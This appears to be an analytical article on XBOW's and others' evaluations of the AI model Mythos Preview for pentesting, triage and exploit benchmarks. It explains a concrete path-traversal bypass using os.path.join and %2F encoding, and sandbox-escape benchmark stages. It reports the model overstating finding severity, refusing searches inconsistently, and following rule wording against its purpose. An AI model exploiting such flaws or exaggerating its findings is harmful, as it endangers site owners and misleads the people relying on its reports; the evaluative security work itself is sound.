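The scores so far came from agents that could send requests to a running website. XBOW also ran its benchmark with only the source code available to the agent. Comparing the results helps show how much of Mythos Preview's success came from reading code and how much from sending requests to the site.

XBOW tested three levels of access: the live site with the source code (white box), the live site alone (black box), and the source code alone, as in an audit.

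Mythos Preview did best with both the source code and the live site. Ziegler reports that losing the live site hurt it more than losing the source code, even though the code alone is enough to reveal every flaw in the set. Losing the live site hurt the other models even more. This result is convenient for XBOW, which sells live testing, and Ziegler openly calls it XBOW's value proposition.

He shows the results in a chart and gives no percentages in the text, but the earlier figures limit how much adding source code could have helped. If Mythos Preview missed about 10% of the flaws without source code, as the 42% reduction suggests, adding the code could raise its score by at most about 10 percentage points. Taking away the live site could lower its score by far more. Part of the contrast therefore comes from how easy the cases are for a strong model with a live site. If the same model solved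 only half the cases in a harder set without code, adding the code could raise its score by more.

GPT-5.5 had already reached this ceiling in April, when Ziegler wrote that its jump in the white-box test was so large that it compressed the chart. The best models all score near the top when they have both the source code and the live site, so the benchmark does little to distinguish them. Their scores differ more in the code-only runs.

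The order also calls for caution because all the applications in the benchmark are open source. An agent that XBOW sends to the live site without the code may still remember some of it from training. An agent attacking a bank would have no such memory of the bank's private code, so going without the source would probably hurt it more than it hurt XBOW's agents. Memory is less useful as a substitute for the live site, because a model can't remember how a particular copy will respond. XBOW's comparison therefore probably understates how much source code helps with private software. The company could check by repeating the comparison on applications whose code has never been public.

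### A safe library, called unsafely

Ziegler says the live site is valuable because many exploitable flaws don't appear as obvious mistakes in an application's code. They come from its configuration, its deployment, or its dependencies, the outside software it relies on. A dependency can be safe, and the code that calls it can look safe, but the combination can still be dangerous.

The choir's download feature could have a flaw of this kind. Suppose the programmer keeps the sheet music in the folder /srv/music and takes the name of the requested file from the end of the web address. She knows that ".." can be used to climb out of a folder, so her code rejects any name that contains it. The code then combines the folder and the file name using os.path.join, a standard Python function for joining the parts of a file's location. For "ave-verum.pdf" the result is /srv/music/ave-verum.pdf. But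 if the second part begins with a slash, the function treats it as a complete location and discards the first part, so a visitor who asks for "/srv/private/members.txt" gets that file.

The function works as Python's documentation describes, so it has no bug. The programmer put a filter in the right place but made a wrong assumption about what the function does, and an auditor who shares that assumption will miss the mistake.

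Even if Mythos Preview spots the flaw, an attacker may be unable to use it. The attacker's request contains a doubled slash because the download page's address ends in one slash and the private file's name begins with another. If the choir's hosting company runs another server in front of the site, and that server merges doubled slashes, the file name arrives without its first slash. The program then looks for the file inside /srv/music, doesn't find it, and sends back an error.

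A tester with access to the live site sees the error and can guess what happened. She writes the slash as %2F, its code in web addresses. The front server doesn't treat %2F as a slash, so it lets the request through. The choir's program then decodes it and returns the private file.

Ziegler recommends that Mythos Preview, when used in XBOW's system, first read the source code for a lead, then probe the live site to see how the weakness shows up there, and then write the exploit.

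An agent without the source code has to find the leading slash by experiment. It has a fair chance because a running site provides many clues. Transmit Security, which sells identity and fraud protection, lists error messages, differences between user roles and variations in response time among them, and describes each request as an experiment that can change the model's picture of the application. An agent without the live site can find the leading slash in the code but can't detect the front server, so it writes an exploit that should work based on the code but doesn't.

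This failure probably explains more of XBOW's result than Ziegler's account does. Configuration and deployment are good reasons why an auditor would miss flaws on a customer's site, but they poorly explain misses in this benchmark, where the code reveals every flaw. XBOW's pass rule requires a working exploit, and an agent with the live site can correct its mistakes as it goes. If it has the wrong address for a page or forgets a token that the site requires with each form, the site's next reply will usually show that something is wrong. An agent with only the code has to get every such detail right by reading.

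The code-only runs test whether the model can write an exploit without feedback, which is harder than auditing code, so a model could identify every flaw in the set and still fail many of the cases. Ziegler doesn't say whether the agent could install the application and attack its own copy, which would have restored much of that feedback. If it could, the size of the drop is more surprising.

The source code also contains a lot that visitors can't reach. An agent can see on a live site which pages exist and which accept input. With only the code, it has to work that out, and it spends part of its effort on parts of the program that don't matter.

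Ziegler supports his explanation with a remark by the software security expert Gary McGraw about the limits of "staring at code". SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* gives a longer version, in which McGraw says that finding design defects takes "a higher-level understanding". The remark is therefore weaker support for live testing than it first appears, because a reviewer can reach that understanding by reading the design documents and working out which parts of a system trust which others, without sending any requests to the site.

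### "Not so well against the source code alone"

SecurityWeek wrote that Mythos Preview excels with the live site and the source code together but does "not so well against the source code alone". This is true if the comparison is with the model's own performance when it has both. But SecurityWeek didn't specify the comparison, so readers could easily conclude that Mythos Preview is worse than other models at analysing source code alone.

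Mythos Preview was probably the best of the models XBOW tested at working from code alone. With both the live site and the code, it was ahead of Opus 4.6 and close to GPT-5.5, and it lost less than the other models when XBOW took the site away. This fits its larger lead over GPT-5.5 in the code-only runs, which the Effective Altruism Forum essay relied on.

(A small loss isn't a sign of strength in itself. A model that was hopeless at using a website would hardly notice its absence. Ziegler takes the smaller loss as another confirmation that reading code is Mythos Preview's greatest strength, and the argument works only because the model also scored highly when it had the site.)

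SecurityWeek left out that other models lost more. It also wrote about "finding problems", though the runs had measured whether the model could exploit them. Still, the full article gave readers roughly the right idea. It repeats XBOW's judgement that the model is "extremely powerful for source code audits" and concludes that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities in code. XBOW still held its view in June, when Ciccone wrote that the company's tests clearly showed the power of both Mythos and GPT-5.5 to find vulnerabilities in source code.

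XBOW's evidence for praising the model as an auditor is weaker than the wording suggests, at least for web applications. It consists of the testers' impressions, the larger cut in misses when the models had the code, and the smaller loss without the site. None of these directly tests auditing. A direct test would require the model to point to the faulty lines and would count its false alarms as well as its hits. Outsiders can't easily provide better evidence because, according to Epoch AI, every benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code is already saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

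CyberScoop, writing in August about XBOW's mid-year research, handled this point better. It said that losing the live site had a big effect on Mythos Preview, as it did on other models, and it described the model's reasoning about source code as "exceptional". It was less clear about GPT-5.5. According to Ford, GPT-5.5 without source code beat the older GPT-5 with it, and GPT-5.5 did better still when it had the code. CyberScoop wrote that GPT-5.5 "performed higher in tests without source code access", which could suggest that the code hindered the model.

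This comparison shows that a newer model can make up for missing source code. It doesn't show how much the live site contributed, because both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had access to it. XBOW's mid-year report, which CyberScoop quotes, therefore goes too far when it also concludes from the comparison that findings came from the ability to prove a flaw against the running system, not from inferring it from the source. The runs without a live site are much better evidence for that view.

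### How a body became a human

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* changed a different part of Ziegler's argument. It correctly quoted his line that a model is "a brain without a body", but also attributed to him the view that a model needs a human with enough "skill and control" to keep up with it.

In Ziegler's post, the body has the skill and control. By "body" he means the harness, which is roughly what XBOW sells. Axios replaced "a body" with "a human", which comes close to reversing his point, because XBOW's product is supposed to run a pentest without a person steering it, and nobody steered the agents in the web benchmark. Axios also applies the requirement to everything these models do, whereas Ziegler considers source code audits mostly work for the brain and says live pentests need a body to match.

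Ziegler's sentence about the body is not evidence for Axios's headline, though Axios may well be right that people are still necessary. It reports that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, saw a false positive rate of about 30% with these models, and curl's volunteers had to sort through the report on their program. Ziegler also says that Mythos Preview needs precise prompts and explicit descriptions of the threats, which people currently often have to write.

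### What Cloudflare and Tenable found when they used their own code

Two companies with access to Mythos Preview have described using it on source code outside XBOW's benchmark. One of them, Cloudflare, whose servers sit in front of a large share of the world's websites, ran the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that when the model found a possible bug, it wrote code to trigger the bug, compiled and ran that code in a scratch area, analyzed what went wrong, and tried again.

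That puts Cloudflare's work somewhere between XBOW's conditions. The model had no live site, but it did have feedback, as it did in Anthropic's own searches. The model can succeed in a set-up like that and still do much worse in one where it apparently can't run the code.

Cloudflare also ran other leading models in the same harness, and those models found a fair number of the same bugs. They typically described an interesting bug well but stopped before establishing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview went on to combine several minor bugs into a working attack. Cloudflare therefore thought Mythos Preview stood out for its exploits, while XBOW called it "extremely powerful" at auditing and "good, but less powerful" at validating exploits.

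These judgements don't have to conflict, because Cloudflare was comparing Mythos Preview with other models, while XBOW was comparing two of the model's own skills. The work also differed, since a small program in a scratch area usually behaves the same way each time and has no login page or front server in the way. Cloudflare published no counts of what each model found, so its comparison can't show how large the difference between the models was.

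Cloudflare's experience complicates the case for the live site. The company got better results by having the model check first whether the code was buggy and then, separately, whether an attacker could reach the bug from outside. For a bug in a shared library, it started a separate agent for each project that used the library. Each agent had an index of where the library's functions appeared across Cloudflare's code, and had to decide whether an attacker's input could reach the bug. Cloudflare considers this tracing stage the one that "matters most".

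Tracing the choir's flaw would mean checking every program that calls os.path.join to see whether a visitor could supply a name that begins with a slash. An organisation that has all of its own code can therefore read it to answer some of the questions that XBOW answers by probing. It would still miss the front server unless that server's settings were among the files.

Cloudflare estimates that a single session with an ordinary coding agent can usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of a hundred-thousand-line repository before the model's context window fills up. The company therefore gave each agent one type of attack, one small area of the code and a description of how the system fits together, and ran about fifty agents at a time. How well a model does "from source code alone" depends heavily on whether someone has narrowed its search in this way.

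Eleven experts at Tenable, which sells software for finding and ranking security weaknesses, worked with the model for a month, using more than 500 hours and 40 billion tokens. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model was far more powerful when it could read the full source code, and that it produced a great many possible flaws. The experts checked whether an attacker could reach and exploit these flaws and whether existing protections blocked them, and found that only a fraction were real exposures. Tenable doesn't say how large the fraction was.

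The number of findings and their severity ratings also varied by as much as 30% between runs with the same prompt and target. A single audit by the model may therefore miss flaws that a second run would find.

Tenable and XBOW agree that reading source code produces leads that have to be tested, but they differ on who benefits. Tenable calls source code the defender's "asymmetric advantage" because outside attackers usually don't have it. If XBOW is right that access to the live site is more valuable than source code, attackers keep the better kind of access, since anyone can send requests to a public website. Tenable also says only defenders can validate findings live. That is true of internal systems, but an attacker can try an exploit on a public site as easily as the owner can, and with less concern about breaking it.

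The GPT-5.5 result suggests that keeping source code secret helps for only a limited time. On XBOW's benchmark, an attacker using GPT-5.5 without the code would do better than one using GPT-5 with the code eight months earlier. A defender who gives GPT-5.5 the code does better than either, so Tenable's advantage is real.

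## Judging commands, threats and findings, and operating a browser

A pentester working on a bank's website must judge whether a command could do damage before she runs it, because customers may be using the site. She also needs to know which kinds of misbehaviour by the site would matter to the bank, and to rule out false alarms before she reports anything. XBOW tested Mythos Preview on all three skills, and the model did less well than it had at finding flaws.

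An automated pentest can do damage quickly. XBOW recommends that customers start with a limit of 250 requests per second and block its agents from any page that deletes accounts or processes payments.

### Whether a command could harm the site

For its command safety test, XBOW collected a large set of borderline scripts and labelled each by hand as safe or unsafe to run against a target. Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview judged 77.8% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and cheaper Anthropic model.

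XBOW had optimised the prompts for Haiku but not for the other two models, so Opus 4.6 is the fairer comparison for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview trails it by only 3.4 percentage points. By the formula used earlier for the web test, XBOW would need roughly 2,200 scripts per model to establish a gap of that size, or fewer if the models tended to fail on the same scripts. Mythos Preview may therefore be no worse than Opus 4.6 at this task, but it shows no sign of being better. That is odd for a model so far ahead of Opus 4.6 elsewhere, and Ziegler admits that the result slightly shocked him.

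The model's accuracy in a real pentest could be much higher than its 77.8% score, because most commands are easy to judge, such as fetching a page, which is harmless, or deleting a database table, which is not. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 commands are borderline, and that the model judges 77.8% of those and all the others correctly. It would make four or five mistakes, for an accuracy of about 99.6%. XBOW has published no score for ordinary commands, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

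A single accuracy figure also gives equal weight to two mistakes with very different consequences. Blocking a safe script wastes one action, while allowing a harmful one might take down a customer's site.

### The letter of a rule and its purpose

XBOW's testers read Mythos Preview's reasoning and found that it often had merit. Some of the scripts the model misjudged complied with the wording of a rule but went against its purpose. Opus 4.6 gave more weight to the purpose, while Mythos Preview gave more weight to the wording.

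Suppose the choir tells its testers not to change or delete any file on the server. To test how the site handles large downloads, an agent writes a script that requests the longest concert recording 5,000 times at once. The script changes no files, so a judge that applies the rule literally allows it. The choir's small server then stops responding on the evening that tickets go on sale. The choir wrote the rule to keep its site working, but didn't think to mention downloads.

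Literal reading can also make a judge too strict. If the choir forbids writing to the database, and the site records the time of every login there, the judge would have to stop the agent from logging in. Ziegler calls the model literal and conservative, but he doesn't break down its errors by type. The scripts that went against the spirit of the rules suggest that at least some of its errors were of the dangerous kind.

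XBOW's prompts may be partly responsible for the result. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results because the new model followed instructions more closely. Mythos Preview may have the same trait, and XBOW had tuned its prompts for an older model. A rule that stated its purpose, such as "do nothing that could stop members from using the site", might well have raised the score, but Ziegler reports no retest with such a rule.

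The low score matters less for XBOW's own product, because a separate model judges the intent and likely effect of every command the attacking model proposes. The judge looks for risks such as destructive operations, changes to accounts or passwords, and activity outside the agreed scope. Fixed rules then catch known harmful patterns that the judge might let through. XBOW shuts down an agent that keeps proposing commands rejected as unsafe, and it pauses the test if the customer's site becomes unavailable. The judge can be a different model from the attacker. XBOW had tuned its prompts for Haiku, which suggests that Haiku was the judge at the time.

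People who run Mythos Preview on its own and rely on its caution have more reason to worry. Cloudflare saw the model refuse to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agree to search the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. Cloudflare concluded that such refusals were real but too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary.

### Which threats matter

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can already do, and what the owner wants to protect. Without one, a tester can't tell whether a behavior is a flaw or an intended feature. Dolan-Gavitt points out that many web applications for home storage servers deliberately let the user read any file on the machine. An agent that fetches a planted string from such a server passes XBOW's strictest kind of check even though it hasn't found a flaw.

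The report on curl had the same weakness, since three of its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities were documented behaviour. Rereading the code could not have corrected that mistake, because the model had misjudged how curl is meant to behave.

Ziegler gives no score for threat modelling and doesn't describe the test. XBOW did publish a table of ratings, which The Decoder describes. It has seven rows, six of which The Decoder names:

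| Task | XBOW's rating |
|---|---|
| Web benchmarks, denormalization vulnerabilities and the V8 sandbox | "Excellent" or "Good" |
| Trace mining | "Good" |
| Threat model | "Fair" |
| Command safety | "Mediocre" |

Neither Ziegler nor The Decoder explains what XBOW means by denormalization vulnerabilities. V8 is the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and its sandbox is a barrier meant to contain an attack on the engine. XBOW put the note "Technically right, practically wrong" beside command safety.

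XBOW gives no scale for its ratings, so they show which tasks XBOW thought the model did better or worse on, but not by how much. The subheading of SecurityWeek's summary called the model's "reasoning capabilities" inconsistent, but Ziegler had praised its reasoning about code and criticised its judgement. The summary also left out the command safety test, the only judgement task for which Ziegler gives percentages.

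### Which findings are real, and how serious they are

XBOW's agents record every command they run and their reasons for running it. Triage means reading these records, called traces, to decide which findings are real. Ziegler judged that Mythos Preview rejected false findings better than many earlier models but also rejected some real ones, when the evidence didn't formally meet the model's criteria or when XBOW had intended a rule to cover more than its wording did.

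The choir's site could produce such a case. Suppose reviewers are instructed to accept a file-reading flaw only if the agent shows the contents of a private file. In one trace, the server instead returns the name of every file in the private folder. A sensible reviewer would report this because no visitor should see that list, but a literal one would reject it because the agent never opened a file.

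Any reviewer faces a trade-off between accepting false findings and missing real flaws. Dolan-Gavitt compares two checks for a flaw that lets visitors read files. Accepting a single request that returns a standard system file lets through more false findings than requiring a script that can fetch any file by name, but the stricter check misses more real flaws. Mythos Preview behaves more like the stricter check. Ziegler gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether the false findings it removed were worth the real flaws it missed.

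Cloudflare was happier with the model's reports. They contained fewer findings hedged with words like "possibly" and clearer steps for reproducing the problem, and the findings took less work to fix or dismiss. But this assessment covers only the findings that the model reported, not any real flaws that it discarded.

Ziegler also complains that the model tends to overstate the practical relevance of what it finds. He gives no figures for this either, but Anthropic's own data are consistent with it. By late May, reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those deserved a high or critical rating. So 165 findings were false, and about three times as many (493) were real but less serious than the model had judged.

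This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the reviewers looked only at findings it had placed in the top two grades, so they could catch ratings that were too high but not ones that were too low. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, avoids most of this problem by using every finding in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%, so the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings.

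The ledger includes findings by other Claude models, so not all of the exaggeration came from Mythos Preview. Garrity also suspects that Anthropic asked for severity ratings with a generic prompt, and that a specialist's prompt would have worked much better.

### What XBOW would do about it

Ziegler concludes that the model needs precise prompts, explicit threat models, and software that checks its findings. It needs these because it reads rules literally and misjudges what matters, so users have to write rules that cover what they mean and tell the model what is important.

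To find flaws like the bank's missing permission check, XBOW recommends that customers supply three test accounts. It attacks from the first, an ordinary user's account. The second has the same privileges and the third has more, and XBOW uses them to learn what each kind of user should be able to see. The customer can also describe each role in words. With this information, the agent guesses less about whether one bank customer should see another's balance.

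XBOW also checks an agent's claims along the way, because an agent tends to build on its early mistakes. *AI for Pentesting* (Ziegler, 2026) explains how XBOW would divide up the search for such a flaw. In the bank's case, the agent would first have to find the account page, then the number of an account it can open there, and then the number of one it can't open when logged out. XBOW verifies each answer before setting the next task.

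Some checks protect the site while testing the claim. SQL injection is a flaw that lets a visitor's input run as a database command, and an agent could prove it by deleting a table. XBOW instead asks the agent for two requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five. A program replays both and measures the difference. This removes any reason to delete the table, which fits Ziegler's advice to set goals that a harmful action cannot satisfy.

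Customers can also plant secret strings in their own applications. According to XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, the program coordinating the test receives only the string's location and a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The program can recognise the right string without knowing it in advance, so the model can't pass the check with a persuasive argument. But the customer has to put the string somewhere private, because an agent may retrieve it from a publicly readable field without finding a flaw.

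XBOW uses generated threat models to check business-logic findings, but Ciccone doesn't say which AI model writes them. An AI model with Mythos Preview's "Fair" grasp of threats could put the same misunderstanding into both the finding and the check.

Cloudflare settled on a similar setup for testing its own code. A second agent, with a different prompt and model, tries to disprove each finding and can't report findings of its own. Cloudflare found this far more effective than telling one agent to be careful.

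### Clicking the right button

An agent can't test most of a bank's website until it logs in, which may require using a browser as a person would. XBOW's visual test has 200 cases from real login pages. In each, it should be obvious which of several small buttons to click, but the model has to give the exact coordinates. Ziegler reported in April that Opus 4.6 clicked correctly in 54.5% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 98.5%. A week later he reported 97.5% for GPT-5.5, two cases behind Opus 4.7.

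XBOW gives no percentage for Mythos Preview. It roughly matched Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Anthropic model, and did much better than Opus 4.6. Its coordinates were not pixel-perfect, but it was good at choosing the right action in the browser.

If a login took five such clicks, each succeeding at the rate in the test, Opus 4.6 would get through without a miss about 5% of the time and Opus 4.7 about 93%. Opus 4.6 could still log in by retrying missed clicks, but it was too slow for XBOW to use it for this job.

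Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is less impressive than it looks. Ziegler thinks recent Anthropic models had been getting worse at precise clicking until the company noticed and reversed the decline. Opus 4.7, a cheaper model, had also recovered.

Logging in also takes more than accurate clicking. GPT-5.5 needed about half as many steps as the next best model, and it recognised a wrong password or a block by the site in about half the time. In XBOW's examples of situations where an agent should give up, GPT-5.5 persisted too long half as often as Opus or earlier GPT models. Ziegler published no matching figures for Mythos Preview.

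## Finding flaws in compiled programs and firmware

XBOW's product tests websites, but its team also tried Mythos Preview on native code, which is compiled to run directly on a processor. Examples include browsers and firmware, the software built into devices. Their flaws often differ in kind from those on websites, and a tester may have to look for them without the source code.

### Memory errors and missing source code

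Much native code is written in C or C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. Suppose the choir buys a handheld ticket scanner whose program reserves space for 32 characters of each ticket holder's name. If the programmer forgot to check the length, a 40-character name spills into adjacent memory. Python would stop with an error, but a C program keeps running, and the result depends on what that memory held. The scanner may just crash. But if the memory helped determine what the program does next, an attacker might be able to take over the device with a carefully made ticket.

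Such a flaw is easier to confirm than to exploit. Developers can confirm it by building a version of the program that stops and reports an error when it touches memory it shouldn't. An attacker has to turn an imprecise overwrite into precise control, usually in several stages, despite defences that rearrange the program's memory each time it starts.

The choir also has no source code for its scanner, because the manufacturer keeps it private. Compiling turns a readable line such as "reject names that are too long" into several processor instructions, and usually discards the names and comments that explained it. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does. An analyst who finds the number 32 in the scanner's instructions must infer whether it is the length of a name, a temperature limit or something else. Firmware is even harder to analyze, because devices use many types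 of processor and operating system, and the program may run only on the device.

### XBOW's results in Chromium, V8 and firmware

Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview found more real bugs in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, than XBOW's earlier baselines did, with fewer false positives. The model also found real flaws in the V8 sandbox, where previous approaches had produced many findings but no real flaws. He calls the reverse-engineering results "among the most striking". The model reasoned through unusual firmware, including combinations of processor and operating system that it couldn't have handled by matching familiar patterns.

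V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, runs code from every website a person visits. Its sandbox isolates the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), this keeps attackers from using a flaw in V8 to get deeper into the browser.

V8's developers assume that attackers will sometimes gain control of the memory inside the sandbox. So a bug that lets a web page corrupt that memory may be a serious flaw in V8, but it doesn't breach the sandbox. A breach has to let an attacker who already controls the memory inside affect something outside. A model that overlooks this can report every memory error as a breach and produce a long list of false findings. It can also dismiss a real breach because the attacker seems to start with too much power.

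Firefox has a different kind of sandbox with a similar rule. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a model trying to escape it may rewrite Firefox's code, provided the changed code runs only inside the sandboxed process. Such changes are a fair way to represent an attacker who has already broken into that process, although altering the application counted as cheating in the cross-site scripting study by Lyu and colleagues.

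Mythos Preview did well with this threat model, although XBOW rated its threat modelling in general as "Fair". A possible reason for the difference is that the sandbox has an exact boundary, which suits a model that reads things literally, while what a bank considers acceptable behaviour is mostly unwritten.

XBOW's text gives no counts for any of this work, so these results are weaker evidence than the web test. "More real bugs with fewer false positives" could describe a rise from three real bugs to four, or from three to thirty. The sandbox result is a little more informative because the earlier figure was zero, but it could mean two true findings or twenty. Ziegler also doesn't say which models supplied the baselines, how long each search ran, or what counted as a "real" bug. Requiring a crash is quite different from requiring a working exploit or a developer's agreement.

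### ExploitBench and the V8 sandbox

*ExploitBench* does give numbers for V8, but for exploiting flaws rather than finding them. It supplies the model with a known flaw and the patch that fixed it, then measures how far the model gets towards an exploit. This is a realistic position for an attacker. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that attackers use patched flaws against the many devices that haven't yet installed the patch, and that the patch shows them where to look.

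The benchmark has 41 V8 flaws and a scale of 16 abilities, from running the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who exploits such a flaw in the deployed version of V8. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 rounds of thinking and tool use per attempt. V8's usual defences stayed on. Software checked every ability without an AI judge. The table shows how many flaws each model took to a given stage in at least one attempt, without coaching.

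| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first row means little, because the patch shows the model which lines to reach. The largest difference is at the sandbox. GPT-5.5 gained some control inside it on 13 flaws and got out on two, while Mythos Preview got out on 21. By the benchmark's counts, Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws, so it failed to get out on at least 14 of them. *ExploitBench* therefore overstates the result when it describes the model's passage through this stage as clean.

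Some accounts give Mythos Preview 21 complete exploits instead of 18. Cheng and colleagues reach the higher number by pooling these runs with a second set, in which the harness prompted the model when it seemed stuck, stopped early or was running out of rounds. The prompts were automatic, although The Decoder called them "human hints". They didn't clearly help, since the runs with prompts produced 16 complete exploits on their own. GPT-5.5 completed one exploit when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Cheng and colleagues later counted two.

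An uncoached attempt with Mythos Preview cost $203.93 on average, compared with $51.40 for GPT-5.5 and $29.56 for Opus 4.7. At those averages, three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000 with Mythos Preview and $6,300 with GPT-5.5. On the flaws that it exploited fully, Mythos Preview was fairly reliable, typically succeeding in two of three attempts.

One of Mythos Preview's exploits surprised Seunghyun Lee, the benchmark's first author. It used a plan that Lee had privately discussed with the person who wrote the original exploit for that flaw, and that they had dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public account from which the model could have copied the technique.

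These results support XBOW's claim that the model understands the V8 sandbox, although getting past the sandbox with a known flaw isn't the same as finding a new one. They are much weaker evidence about websites. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, co-author David Brumley warned that the same models might perform differently on a web application. XBOW's web test supports his warning, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed similarly in it. Even in Chrome, a complete exploit on this scale gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab, and other defences still protect the rest of the computer.

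The test has since become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model scored 100%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have benefited from published material about the older ones. Either way, Mythos Preview would probably exploit a smaller share of fresh V8 flaws than the 18 out of 41 it exploited in the test.

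### ExploitGym and a wider range of software

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is smaller in *ExploitGym*, at 157 exploits to 120. *ExploitGym* draws its 898 flaws from more kinds of software, with 520 in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch, and has two hours to produce an exploit.

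Those totals come from runs with the standard defences switched off. The researchers then switched the defences on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. This table gives the number of exploits without and with defences.

| Software | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107, then 25 | 71, then 10 | 12, then 0 |
| V8 | 38, then 17 | 27, then 3 | 2, then 0 |
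| Linux kernel | 12, then 3 | 22, then 8 | 1, then 0 |
| Total | 157, then 45 | 120, then 21 | 15, then 0 |

The defences included V8's sandbox, and Mythos Preview again did much better against it than GPT-5.5. The result was therefore the same on two benchmarks that use different flaws and rules. But GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, with and without defences, so Mythos Preview's advantage doesn't extend to all native code. Both models did far better than Opus 4.6.

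A score of 157 out of 898 also understates the models' ability, because some of the flaws can't be exploited in this way. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% can be. If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws and GPT-5.5 about 21%. More time would also have helped Mythos Preview. In a longer trial, it was still producing new exploits well after the two-hour mark, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress within half an hour.

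One result of the test relates more closely to XBOW's interest in discovery. Models sometimes took control of the target through a different flaw from the one they had been given, in some cases because they had decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times and Mythos Preview 69, but these cases didn't count as successes. If they are included, the two models are nearly level, at 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. Some of the other flaws may have been publicly known, however, so not all of these cases are necessarily discoveries.

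Two details of the set-up could have helped Mythos Preview slightly. It received an extra file of instructions, according to *ExploitGym*, although Cheng and colleagues say every model had identical prompts. Also, only a Claude model judged whether Mythos Preview had used the intended flaw, while most other models had a second judge from OpenAI. In a check against human experts, the Claude judge was wrong in two of 58 cases, both times because it was too lenient. That is unlikely to explain a gap of 37 exploits.

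The paper gives no cost for Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5 averaged $34.55 per task. Later scores from other companies are hard to compare with the paper's, because VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* gives OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.5 as 25.95%, nearly twice the paper's 13.4%.

Both benchmarks provide the source code, so neither tests reverse engineering. XBOW's firmware result therefore has the least outside support of the three. Irregular has documented a similar success, but with a different model, GPT-6 Astra, which worked out how system components behaved on an up-to-date phone and found a flaw in how it handled text messages.

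### 271 fixes in Firefox and one in curl

The largest public count of new flaws found in native code comes from Firefox. Version 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, of which Mozilla rated 180 high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla had been fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and in April 2026 it fixed 423 from all sources. An early version of Mythos Preview found the 271, according to Mozilla's first announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

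Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in an earlier search, and Anthropic points out that Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many. But the Opus search lasted two weeks, and Mozilla afterwards built its own harness, ran it on many machines in parallel and refined it with Firefox's engineers. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better harness for the improvement, and its figures don't show how much each contributed. The share of flaws that Mozilla rated high severity hardly changed, from 64% of the earlier flaws (14 of 22) to 66% of the 271 found with Mythos Preview.

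Mozilla can rate a flaw as high severity without having a working exploit. It usually gives this rating when a flaw causes a dangerous kind of memory error, and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. An attacker would usually need to combine several such flaws to take over the browser.

Mozilla and outside researchers had spent years searching Firefox for flaws, partly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Yet one of the flaws was 15 years old and another was 20. The first depended on a precise combination of rare conditions in distant parts of the browser, which a fuzzer is unlikely to hit by chance. Fuzzing is also known to be poor at finding ways out of Firefox's sandbox. A thorough search by one method can therefore miss hundreds of flaws that another method can find. The Next Web's *Mozilla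 patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that it had seen no flaws that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

In the eight to ten months before the Mythos Preview scan, other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, including a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. The scan found one low-severity vulnerability and no memory errors that an attacker could use. Epoch AI counts the other four reported vulnerabilities as false positives, but Stenberg counts only three, because one was a real bug, though not a security flaw.

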